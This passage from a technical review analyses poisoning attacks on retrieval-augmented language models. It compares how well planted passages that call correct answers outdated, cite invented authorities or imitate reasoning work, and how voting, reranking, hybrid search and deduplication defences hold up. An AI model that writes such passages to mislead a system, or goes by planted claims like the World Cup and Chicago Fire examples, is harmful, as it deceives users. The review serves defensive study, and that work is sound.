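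An AuthChain passage covers every person, place or event in the question and the relations between them, so that it supports the false answer on its own. Genuine evidence for such questions is often scattered over several documents. The passage also gives a recent date and cites an institution that supposedly confirms the answer. Unlike a CorruptRAG passage, it does not need to name the correct answer.

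With k = 5, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions across six models. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A single PoisonedRAG passage averaged 59.5%, 44.8% and 56.2% in the same test.

The researchers also planted the evidence chain and the authority text separately. On Natural Questions, the figures were:

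| Passage | Retrieved in top five | Average attack success | Success divided by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence chain alone | 93% | 62% | 66% |
| Authority text alone | 65% | 55% | 85% |
| Both | 94% | 78% | 83% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often each passage worked once the model read it, though it is slightly too high if the model gave some false answers without the passage. On this estimate, the authority text was about as persuasive as the full passage but was often not retrieved, and the evidence chain mainly fixed that. On HotpotQA, however, the retriever returned both parts 99% of the time, yet the combination still beat either part by about 10 to 15 points, so the evidence chain must also have helped persuade the model.

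Rewording the question changed AuthChain's average success only slightly, perhaps because the attack doesn't rely on an exact copy of the question. Success fell by 3 points on MS MARCO and 2 on Natural Questions, and rose by about 2 on HotpotQA. Earlier conversation had a larger effect. When three rounds of related dialogue preceded the target question, AuthChain's average success with GPT-3.5 fell from 79% to 57%, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 57% to 22%. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may contain evidence for the correct answer.

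The experiments cover short factual questions and public corpora, so it is unknown how AuthChain affects open-ended questions or a private corpus whose editors check new material. In a separate test, the authority text also made false documents more effective when correct documents outnumbered them.

### A story about changed knowledge

*ToxicRAG* extends the idea of outdated knowledge into a short narrative. The passage states that people used to accept the correct answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several organizations that supposedly now endorse the target answer. For example, Greg Wise played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but one passage states that earlier records credited him because of mislabelled archives and that Hugh Grant played the role.

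Across four small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and two versions of Llama 3), the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. It matched or beat CorruptRAG, AuthChain and a single PoisonedRAG passage in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

The low MS MARCO figures are mainly a retrieval problem. A planted passage reached the top five for only 66% of those questions, so a success rate of 61% to 63% is close to the maximum that retrieval allowed. With PoisonedRAG's passage, the system retrieved a planted passage for 88% of questions but gave the target answer for only 34% to 43%. In the published examples, ToxicRAG's passages don't begin with the question, which may explain why they rank lower than PoisonedRAG's.

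Adding detail to the story brought little benefit. Naming 5 or 25 authorities made little difference, and most of the success came from the first draft, before a language model revised it. However, these observations come from single runs, and results vary considerably between runs. With what appear to be the same settings, the paper reports 88% for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions in its main test but 71% in its comparison of retrievers, with 80% and 70% on HotpotQA and 62% and 56% on MS MARCO. Perhaps the runs drew different questions. Because results for the same attack vary this much, ToxicRAG's leads of at most 11 points over its rivals are weak evidence that it is more effective.

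### A passage that imitates reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help them notice when a retrieved passage contradicts the rest. The attack by Song and colleagues targets this process. Its planted passage imitates a model's reasoning by considering the evidence on the question and arriving at the target answer. If the model rejects the passage, the attacker uses the model's stated reasons to rewrite it.

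After up to three rounds of revision, a single passage gave these results with k = 5:

| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 74% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 59% | 52% | 71% |

Without revision, the rates were only 21% to 47%. Revision helped with both retrieval and generation, the two conditions described at the start of the report. For DeepSeek-R1 on MS MARCO, for example, it raised the retrieval rate from 73% to 90% and the success rate after retrieval from 48% to 74%.

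The attack needs much more access than CorruptRAG or AuthChain because the attacker must query the target system repeatedly, see its reasoning and the documents it retrieved, and replace the planted passage between attempts. Hiding the system's reasoning would remove much of this feedback. The passages also usually work less well on models other than the one they were made for. When Song and colleagues tried each passage on the other two models, success fell in 15 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 65%. The three increases all occurred with Qwen3 as the new target.

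A smaller test compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One kind of planted instruction succeeded for 65% of questions on the standard model and 32% on the reasoning model. The success rate of PoisonedRAG's false claim fell only from 58% to 51%, and that of the imitation of reasoning rose from 72% to 74%. Reasoning seems to have protected this model much more from a crude instruction than from false evidence. But the test covered only one pair of small models, and Song and colleagues did not report how an ordinary false passage performs against the three large ones.

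### Responding to the genuine evidence

Each of these attacks gives the model a reason to disregard the genuine evidence. The passages planted by CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG explain why other sources still give the correct answer. AuthChain's passage offers a more complete and apparently more authoritative account than the other passages. Song and colleagues' passage rebuts the evidence the model relied on when it rejected an earlier draft of that passage.

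Suppose two genuine passages name Uruguay as the first World Cup winner and an ordinary planted passage names Brazil. Nothing explains the conflict, and both the number of sources and the model's own training favour Uruguay. If the planted passage also says that older sources wrongly name Uruguay, the two genuine passages look like the errors it described. They contain no rebuttal, because their writers had never heard of the claim about Brazil. Real corrections have the same form, so a model that ignored all such passages would also miss genuine updates.

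*DenialRAG* tests this explanation most directly. Its own passage names the correct answer, calls it a misconception and gives a reason for the supposed mistake. The researchers then removed or changed parts of it. The table shows success averaged over three question sets and four models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash).

| Version of the passage | Average attack success |
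|---|---|
| Full passage | 75% |
| Denial shortened to one sentence | 71% |
| Denial that does not name the correct answer | 67% |
| No denial, false answer only | 58% |

Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 points, more than any other change. Most of the benefit came from a single sentence, and roughly half of it depended on naming the correct answer. This goes against the intuition that an attacker should avoid mentioning the correct answer because doing so could prompt the model to answer from its training instead.

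Even so, the passage without a denial succeeded for 58% of questions. A confident false statement already has an effect on its own, and responding to the genuine evidence adds to it.

### Reading more passages

If a planted passage can explain away the genuine ones, retrieving more genuine passages should help less than it does against PoisonedRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that CorruptRAG's success stayed about the same on Natural Questions and MS MARCO as k, the number of retrieved passages, rose from 5 to 30. At k = 30, the planted passage is one of 30, or about 3% of the retrieved passages.

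Two separate experiments with GPT-5-mini are consistent with this over a smaller range. *DenialRAG* measured 83% for the rewritten CorruptRAG passage on Natural Questions with k = 5, and Korn measured 82% with k = 10. Both used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The questions and scoring rules differed, so the close match is partly luck, but the results give no sign that doubling k weakened the attack.

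*ToxicRAG* tested a wider range of retrieval depths (k), from 5 to 100, and compared three single-passage attacks under the same settings. Success changed differently for each attack as k grew, so not all single-passage attacks resist dilution. The result is difficult to interpret further because each point is a single run and, as the researchers note, very long inputs may have been cut off.

The two tests also added different kinds of text. CorruptRAG searched corpora of millions of passages, so the extra passages were probably on topic, though many may not have contained the answer. ToxicRAG's Natural Questions corpus held just over 200 texts, including the planted ones, so setting k to 100 returns almost half of it, mostly text about other questions. This shows how the model handles irrelevant text, including false claims on other subjects, but is a poor test of whether more genuine evidence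 would help. CorruptRAG's result is the better guide to what to expect with a large corpus, at least for the model tested and up to 30 passages.

### Comparing the papers

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the success rate.

| Study | Genuine texts searched for Natural Questions | k | How it scores success | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Poisoning Attacks* | 2.68 million | 5 | Language model judge | 100 random |
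| *One Shot Dominance* | Original corpus | 5 | Substring matching | Zou and colleagues' 100 |
| Korn | 2.68 million | 10 | Judge, and the correct answer must be absent | 921 with a relevant passage in the top ten |
| *DenialRAG* | No size in its set-up | 5 | Substring matching | 100 answered correctly without an attack |
| *ToxicRAG* | 115–127 | 5 | Judge from the same model that wrote the passages | 100 random |
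| Song and colleagues | No size in their set-up | 5 | Manual check | 100 random |

The main results for CorruptRAG and AuthChain therefore come from full corpora, while ToxicRAG's do not. Qian's white-box attack was also tested on the full MS MARCO corpus, where one planted passage among 8.8 million genuine ones succeeded for 54.8% of questions.

ToxicRAG's results come from a small corpus and can't be extrapolated to one with millions of passages. In a full corpus, its planted passage would compete with more passages for a place in the top five. But every genuine passage in the small corpus was labelled as relevant to a target question, whereas in a full corpus the retriever might return no passage that contains the answer to some questions.

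Several papers reran one another's attacks, and their results give a better idea of how much the setting matters. These are the success rates on Natural Questions, given as a range where a study tested several models.

| Study | Ordinary passage | CorruptRAG, rewritten | AuthChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Poisoning Attacks* | 52–69% | 85–95% | not tested |
| *One Shot Dominance* | 44–67% | not tested | 74–81% |
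| *DenialRAG* | 33–68% | 44–83% | 38–87% |
| *ToxicRAG* | 30–46% | 73–77% | 80–83% |
| Korn | 33% | 83% | not tested |

(Korn's ordinary passage does not repeat the question, while the others are PoisonedRAG passages.)

Differences between models explain only part of the spread in success rates. With GPT-4o, the ordinary passage succeeded for 61% of MS MARCO questions in the CorruptRAG paper, but for 25% in both *One Shot Dominance* and *DenialRAG*. With Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, it succeeded for 62% in *One Shot Dominance* and 27% in *ToxicRAG*.

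Success rates differ between papers partly because of how attacks are scored. The CorruptRAG researchers tested the ordinary passage on MS MARCO and got 58% with substring matching, 69% with their judge and 73% by hand. The choice of questions also matters. *DenialRAG* leaves out questions that the system got wrong without an attack, and those are probably easier to flip. Each group also generated its own versions of rival attacks, and a weak version makes the group's own method look better. With GPT-4o, the rewritten CorruptRAG passage succeeded for 85% to 89% of questions in its creators' tests but 36% to 57% in *DenialRAG*. AuthChain's rates with the same model were 81% to 88% in its creators' tests and 38% to 67% in *DenialRAG*.

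Across the CorruptRAG paper, *DenialRAG*, and *ToxicRAG*, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG did better than a PoisonedRAG passage in all 48 combinations of model and question set. It also did better in Korn's larger test. AuthChain did better than a PoisonedRAG passage on average in every paper that tested it, though in *DenialRAG* it did slightly worse in three of 24 combinations.

The ranking among the specially designed attacks is much less certain. AuthChain beat CorruptRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA in *ToxicRAG*, but CorruptRAG had the higher average on all three question sets in *DenialRAG*. The exact success rates are also unreliable as predictions, because each applies to one combination of model, questions and scoring rule. Another reasonable combination can halve a figure such as 95%.

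### Results on newer models

CorruptRAG's original tests used only GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and ToxicRAG tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *DenialRAG* provides the best evidence on later models. The table shows its results averaged over the three question sets and includes GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | Ordinary passage | AuthChain | CorruptRAG, rewritten | DenialRAG |
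|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. CorruptRAG worked far better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 than on GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 gave the target answer about as often with AuthChain and DenialRAG as with an ordinary passage, but almost twice as often when the passage presented the correct answer as outdated.

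The explanation above is incomplete, because DenialRAG also names and rejects the correct answer, yet doing so brought no benefit on GPT-5.5. The kind of reason given for the rejection must matter too. A strong model may be able to check an alleged misconception against what it learned in training, but not a development that supposedly came later. Models trained to use search results may also have learned to prefer recent information. Neither explanation has been tested directly. None of the tests of these attacks described here includes a Claude or Gemini model.

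How a system uses its model can matter as much as which model it uses. Korn ran CorruptRAG against four systems built on GPT-5-mini. The standard system gave the target answer to 83% of questions. The rate was 46% for an agent that could search repeatedly and reword its queries, and 52% for a system in which copies of the model debated the passages, though the debating system often failed to answer even without an attack. The most resistant system, at 27%, wrote code to examine every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600. Korn could not determine whether the additional evidence or the way the system processed it helped more.

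More searching does not always protect a system from a planted passage. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studied systems that search many times and write up their conclusions. Across six configurations, the systems never reached the chosen false conclusion without misleading documents. They adopted it an average of 54.7% of the time with one such document and 58.3% with five. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results for six frontier models. Their accuracy fell sharply even though they had unlimited access to truthful sources, and they did little extra searching to resolve the conflict.

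## Whether planted passages must outnumber genuine evidence

An ordinary planted passage changes the answer to about half of the target questions when it is one of five passages, and specially written ones change more. These results don't necessarily show that planted passages can succeed when genuine evidence outnumbers them, because many genuine passages share the question's subject without answering it, and so don't contradict the false claim.

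### Three versions of the claim

Suppose a system retrieves k passages, of which m are planted and a are answer-bearing, meaning that they state or imply the correct answer. The claim that planted passages must outnumber genuine evidence could then mean three things:

- They must be most of the results: m > k/2
- They must outnumber the answer-bearing passages: m > a
- They must outweigh the answer-bearing passages in the model's judgement: m × w_p > a × w_g + b

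Here w_p is the influence of one planted passage, w_g is that of one answer-bearing passage, and b is that of what the model learned in training. The last formula is a simplification, since a fifth passage probably adds less than the first.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example from Natural Questions about the number of episodes in season four of *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24. The retriever's highest-scoring genuine passage was a note about which audience ratings a table used.

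Suppose the system retrieves five passages: the planted one, one that gives the correct number, 23, and three like the note about ratings. If the model answers 24, the first claim is false, because planted passages were only a fifth of the results. The second claim is harder to judge because only two passages give a number of episodes, and they disagree. A 1–1 tie is little evidence of what would happen if three passages gave 23.

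The third claim can become circular, because one can describe any successful attack as having outweighed the evidence. To test it, researchers have to keep the numbers of planted and genuine passages fixed and change something else, such as the wording of the planted passages.

### How much opposition a planted passage meets

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counted how many of the top five retrieved passages contained the answer to each of 50 Natural Questions queries when the system was not under attack. GPT-4o-mini judged each passage. Only a few queries had four passages that contained the answer, and most had fewer than three. If one of the five passages is planted, there may therefore be only one or two others that contradict it, or none.

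The paper's own results cast doubt on its claim that PoisonedRAG's planted passages must outnumber the passages with the correct answer. One ordinary planted passage succeeded for more than half of the Natural Questions. If the claim were right, none of the other four passages for those questions would contain the correct answer. That seems unlikely for so many questions, because similar systems answer most of them correctly without an attack.

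Retrieved passages also contradict each other without an attack, so a planted passage that disagrees with the others is not unusual. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites one study in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even though the questions were unambiguous, and another in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered overconfidently.

### Adding on-topic text and adding answers

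Su and colleagues found evidence that planted passages need not outnumber genuine ones to affect a model's answers. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, one planted passage and a growing number of ordinary passages from the corpus, and measured how closely each model's answers matched the correct ones. The scores barely improved as the planted share shrank.

The scores fell steadily when the researchers raised the number of planted passages from one to five while keeping the total at ten. The researchers suggest that the absolute number of planted passages matters more than their share, at least when the system retrieves few passages. Adding passages written to state the correct answer clearly helped, most of all when there were many planted passages.

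Two results described earlier show the same contrast. In Zou and colleagues' controlled test, two planted passages among five succeeded for 76% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted passages held a slightly larger share of the top five but succeeded for only 11% after the researchers added correct texts. That attack was weaker even without those texts, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

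### One planted passage against several correct ones

The most direct way to test the second claim is to add correct evidence until it outnumbers the planted passage. For each question, *Practical Poisoning Attacks* used one planted passage and added five passages that stated the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added passages and also answered the questions. The table shows the attack success rate before and after adding these passages.

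| Question set | Ordinary passage | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% | 97% → 74% |
| MS MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% | 96% → 77% |

(The paper's discussion of the Natural Questions results says that the added evidence reduced the ordinary passage's success to 1%. Its appendix shows that this figure belongs to HotpotQA.)

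Adding five opposing passages nearly defeated the ordinary planted passage, but CorruptRAG's passage, which dismisses the correct answer as outdated, still succeeded for about three-quarters of questions. If all five reached the model, the planted passage was outnumbered by at least five to one. The paper does not report how many were retrieved, but the ordinary passage's low success rate suggests that many were.

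The test may overstate the effect of the added evidence on the ordinary passage. The system retrieved ten passages when the evidence was added, but the "before" figures match the paper's main results, which used five. Some of the drop could come from retrieving more passages. This matters less for CorruptRAG, because its success in the same paper hardly changed with the number of passages retrieved.

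*One Shot Dominance*, the paper that introduced AuthChain, varied the proportion of correct to false documents. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They made plain false passages by changing the answer in genuine documents, then made a second version that cited an institution and a recent date. They mixed each version with correct documents, which made up 50%, 67% or 75% of the context, or up to three correct documents for each false one.

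| Model | False passage | 50% correct | 67% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | With authority | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4 | With authority | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | With authority | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

When there were as many false documents as correct ones, the plain passages succeeded for an average of 32% of questions. If only numbers mattered, the rate would be about half. The models probably favoured the correct answer because they had learned it in training, an effect represented by b in the formula above. The average fell to 13% with two correct documents for each false one and to 9% with three.

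The passages with an authority averaged 61% success at a tie and 45% at both other proportions, so a third correct document did not reduce the average further. Being outnumbered lowered their success by 16 points, but a minority passage with a convincing source remained effective. Each percentage has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the small rises between 67% and 75% are probably noise.

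The paper also tested the models with correct documents in the minority. When false passages outnumbered correct ones three to one, the models' answers still contained the correct answer for an average of 73% of questions, down from 80% when the numbers were equal. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 87% to 80%. Some answers counted as correct may also have mentioned the false answer, but the result suggests that outnumbering the correct evidence doesn't always let an attacker succeed.

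This looks inconsistent with Zou and colleagues' 88% success rate on HotpotQA when four of five passages were planted. One likely reason for the difference is that their fifth passage, though genuine, may not have contained the correct answer, while every correct document in the AuthChain test supported the correct answer.

### What gives a passage more weight

The authority text in these tests changed a passage's influence without changing any numbers. Other experiments point to recency, repetition and the system's instructions.

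*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models artificial conflicts between written summaries, numerical data and the output of external tools. The models followed cues about recency more consistently than explicit statements about source reliability. This may help explain why planted passages that call the correct answer outdated work so well, although the experiment did not include any.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) studied repetition using 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with an average of nine web passages each. Four models' answers agreed with the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. This is weak evidence that models count passages, because the passages changed only 10% to 22% of their answers, and the models may often have agreed with the majority before reading them.

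In a more revealing test, the models received only passages that opposed their initial answer. Rewordings of a single passage changed 70% to 77% of answers, while separate passages from the web changed 63% to 68%. The models apparently did not treat the rewordings as one source, as a careful reader should treat an attacker's five passages, which usually restate one invented claim.

Repetition had less effect when the models were first given one passage on each side. They changed their answers less often, and extra rewordings lost their effect sooner. Under this condition, separate passages influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than rewordings did, though repetition still had more influence on some smaller models.

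The number of passages supporting each answer can have a modest effect when every passage is true. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 ambiguous questions with two valid answers. One passage supported the first answer, and one to three supported the second. As the imbalance grew, Llama-3.3-70B more often left out the answer with less support, but its score fell by at most 8%.

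An operator can also change how much planted passages affect the answer by changing the prompt. Su and colleagues planted five passages per question, retrieved ten and compared a neutral prompt with a sceptical one that allowed the model to reject misleading passages. With Contriever on Natural Questions, the sceptical prompt raised GPT-4's score from 45% to 70% and GPT-4o's from 68% to 83%. It made little difference to GPT-3.5 (41% and 39%) or Llama-3-8B (25% and 28%). The retrieved passages were the same under both prompts, so the stronger models improved by relying more on their own knowledge. This would not help with private or recent facts that the model never learned.

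### Systems that take a vote

Some defences make the number of planted passages decisive. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Because the model never reads the passages together, a planted passage can't discredit the others, for example by claiming they are outdated, and it gets only one vote.

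The simplest version is a majority vote on multiple-choice questions, and passages that don't answer the question abstain. Suppose c of the remaining genuine passages vote for the correct answer and r vote for the most popular wrong one. The correct answer is guaranteed to win against m planted passages if:

c − r > m

Take a system that retrieves ten passages, and assume that r is zero and that planted passages displace only passages that would have abstained.

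| Correct votes | Planted passages needed to tie | Planted passages needed to win | Winning share of the ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0 | none | 1 | 10% |

The attacker has to outnumber the passages that give the correct answer, but never needs more than half of the results in these examples. If only one passage gives the correct answer, two planted passages win the vote, even though eight of the ten passages are genuine. The attacker needs fewer planted passages if a genuine passage contains the same mistake. For example, if four passages give the correct answer and one genuine passage contains the mistake, three planted passages are enough to tie.

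Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps the frequent ones and has the model write a final answer from those. Another combines the model's predictions for each successive word.

In its default settings for short answers, the keyword version keeps any keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in at least three answers if that is fewer, so a keyword doesn't need a majority to survive. The filter removes a claim made by only one passage only when at least six passages give an answer. In the *Chicago Fire* example, both 23 and 24 would survive, and the model would have to choose between them without seeing the passages.

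#### What the guarantee covers

RobustRAG's guarantee covers only up to a stated number of planted passages, but within that limit it holds for any text in any position, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Researchers calculate the guarantee for each question from the clean passages and the known correct answer, so an operator can't check whether it covers a live question.

Xiang and colleagues tested the defense with ten passages, one planted and the rest from Google Search. On Natural Questions, they could guarantee a correct answer for 26% to 36% of questions, depending on the model and method, while accuracy without an attack was 53% to 62%. So for roughly a third to more than half of the questions that the system normally got right, they could not guarantee a correct answer when one passage was planted.

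Thin evidence explains only part of this gap, and much of it seems to come from the difficulty of combining free text. On multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a news question dataset, the guarantee covered 69% to 71%, compared with normal accuracy of 78% to 81%. On the short-answer version, it covered only 31% to 38%, compared with 61% to 71%.

An attack can fail even when a defence offers no guarantee against it. With one PoisonedRAG passage planted among ten, RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 37–38% to 5–12% on Natural Questions and from 76–80% to 3–15% on RealtimeQA. The guarantee shrank as the number of planted passages grew, and reached zero at five of ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that no defence of this kind can work unless useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying only on the passages could not tell which to believe.

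If no single genuine passage contains the whole answer to a question that combines several facts, the model may abstain on each one, and a planted passage that gives a complete answer could win with a single vote. Xiang and colleagues did not test such questions but suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

#### Later voting systems

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with separate answers, but then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers are consistent and gives those passages to the language model together. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

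If the system detects contradictions perfectly, it keeps all the genuine passages and no others as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted. If detection is imperfect, the proof holds when up to a fifth of the passages are planted, and the chance of error shrinks as the number of retrieved passages grows. Both results assume that every genuine passage is relevant to the question. In practice, the system discards passages from which the model can't answer, so planted passages only have to outnumber the genuine ones that remain.

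In one test with 50 retrieved passages, ReliabilityRAG kept reasonable accuracy with up to 40% of them corrupted, while RobustRAG's accuracy collapsed at a much lower percentage. But Shen and colleagues had cleaned the dataset so that every document was relevant, so the test doesn't show what happens when few of the retrieved passages contain relevant evidence.

The tie-breaking rule, which favors the higher-ranked passage, could also help an attacker. The rule makes sense for a search engine with a long record of ranking reputable sites above spam, but a plain dense retriever lacks that protection. When Su and colleagues planted five passages per question, Contriever ranked one of them first for 59% of Natural Questions and 98% of HotpotQA questions. In those cases, ReliabilityRAG would resolve a 1–1 tie by keeping the planted passage and discarding the correct one.

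*PRA-RAG* (2026) looks for a majority without comparing answers. It samples several subsets of the retrieved passages, turns each subset into an embedding and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the embeddings. It then uses the text at the centre of that region as evidence for the answer. This should exclude a few planted passages that differ from the rest, but if most genuine passages are on topic without containing the answer, the central text may not contain it.

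Voting gives little or no protection when planted passages fill the results. Chen and colleagues tested RobustRAG, a voting defence, against the full PoisonedRAG attack. Planted passages took nearly all the retrieved places, so almost every vote was for the false answer. The black-box version of the attack succeeded for 74% of questions without the defence and 76% with it. The white-box version succeeded for 84% without it and 77% with it.

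### Rival attackers

Planted passages can also compete with each other. Questions about elections or products could attract several attackers who want different false answers. Chen and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly choosing a question and a random group of attacks, each with its own target answer. The retrieval score in the table combines how many of an attack's passages the system retrieved with how much of the results they filled. A score of 1 means they filled every place.

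| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval score alone | Retrieval score against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Most attacks failed because competing passages displaced theirs from the retrieved results. These often came from GASLITE, which optimises its text against the retriever. An attack's success rate when tested alone poorly predicted whether it would beat other attacks. AdvDecoding succeeded far less often than black-box PoisonedRAG when each was tested alone, but consistently beat it when the two competed directly.

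The researchers estimated a strength θ for each attack, from which the chance that attack A beats attack B is:

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and black-box PoisonedRAG's was −0.23, which gives GASLITE an 87% chance of winning between the two.

GASLITE's lead came only partly from retrieval. It still dominated when the researchers put one passage from each attack directly into the results, so the content of the passages decided the outcome when their numbers were equal. Attackers also benefited from knowing what a rival had planted. An attack called ContentPoison succeeded for 36% of questions alone and 10% when a rival planted passages at the same time. It never succeeded when its passages were planted first, but succeeded for 40% when the attacker could read the rival's passages before writing its own.

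When attackers compete, planted passages can make up most of the results without any attacker winning. Suppose a voting system retrieves ten passages, four with the correct answer and three from each of two attackers promoting different false answers. Six of the ten are planted, but the correct answer wins 4–3–3. If only two genuine passages contained the correct answer, the attackers would tie for first and the user would probably get one of their false answers.

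### Which claim holds for which system

The answer depends on whether the model reads the passages together and on what the planted passage says.

| System and attack | Must planted passages be most of the results? | Must they outnumber answer-bearing passages? | Must they carry more weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads passages together, ordinary false passage | No | Not strictly, but success falls sharply if they don't | Yes |
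| Reads passages together, passage that discredits other sources or cites an authority | No | No | Yes |
| Takes a strict vote on separate answers | Only if nearly every genuine passage gives the correct answer | Yes, apart from ties | No, each passage has one vote |

The first claim is therefore wrong for most systems. The second is a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary false passages, though the evidence shows a gradual decline rather than a sharp threshold. The third holds whenever the model reads the passages together, but using it to predict whether an attack will succeed requires measuring how much weight that model gives that kind of passage. The added-evidence and mixed-evidence tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and older models, so the weights may differ for current ones. In *DenialRAG*, CorruptRAG succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 than on GPT-4o, which gives little reason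 to expect newer models to follow the majority of passages.

Under a strict vote, an attacker needs one more passage than the number that contain the correct answer, instead of just one persuasive passage. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries counted above, the attacker would need three passages or fewer.

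## What reranking, deduplication and filtering change

Most of the experiments described so far use a short pipeline that searches the corpus once and gives the top k passages to a language model. A production system may also reword the question, combine two kinds of search, drop duplicates, rerank the results, favour some sources and filter out suspicious text. Each step can change P(m), the chance that m planted passages reach the model, or f(m), the chance that they flip the answer once they do.

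### Rewriting the question

Many systems have a language model reword the user's question before searching. Planted passages match the original wording, so rewording should mainly reduce how many of them are retrieved.

The results of Zou and colleagues' rewording test, described earlier, mostly fit this explanation. On Natural Questions, success fell from 97% to 87% as the share of planted passages in the top five fell from 96% to 83%. Given the flip rates from their controlled test, an 83% share implies a success rate between about 83% and 93%, so the loss of planted passages from the top five can account for the whole drop. On MS MARCO, the planted share fell from 89% to 70%, which implies a success rate between 69% and 89%. The measured rate was 79%.

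HotpotQA doesn't fit, because success fell by six points even though planted passages still filled all five places. Some rewordings may have changed the question's meaning, or the model may rely slightly less on a claim when the passage no longer repeats the question exactly.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording in a system that also reranked its results. PoisonedRAG's success rate on 500 Natural Questions fell from 35% to 30%, but the share of correct answers stayed at 29%.

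### Combining keyword and embedding search

Hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search, then merges the two lists. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by its rank on both lists:

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

Suppose a planted passage ranks first in the embedding search but 200th in the keyword search. Its combined score is 0.020, so a genuine passage that ranks tenth in both searches places above it with 0.029. A planted passage that ranks first in both searches scores 0.033 and remains first.

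Hybrid search should therefore work best against text that an attacker has tuned to an embedding model without including the question's keywords. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that, in its tests, a simple mix of the two searches blocked every attack that used the retriever's gradients to tune a pair of documents. Hybrid search helped much less against Qian's white-box passage, which reads as ordinary text on the topic. With one such passage per question, the attack's success rate fell only from 57.5% to 52.3%.

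A passage that repeats the question has an advantage in both keyword and embedding search. Sung and colleagues found that repeating the question explained most of the damage that planted documents did to keyword rankings. When they tested a small embedding model, planted text that only repeated the question reached the results every time.

### Removing duplicates

The simplest form of deduplication computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every text and deletes any text whose hash matches another's. Zou and colleagues tried this against both versions of their attack on all three question sets. Neither the success rate nor the share of planted passages in the top five results changed in any of the six tests. GPT-4 had written each claim separately, so the five passages for a question had different wording and therefore different hashes.

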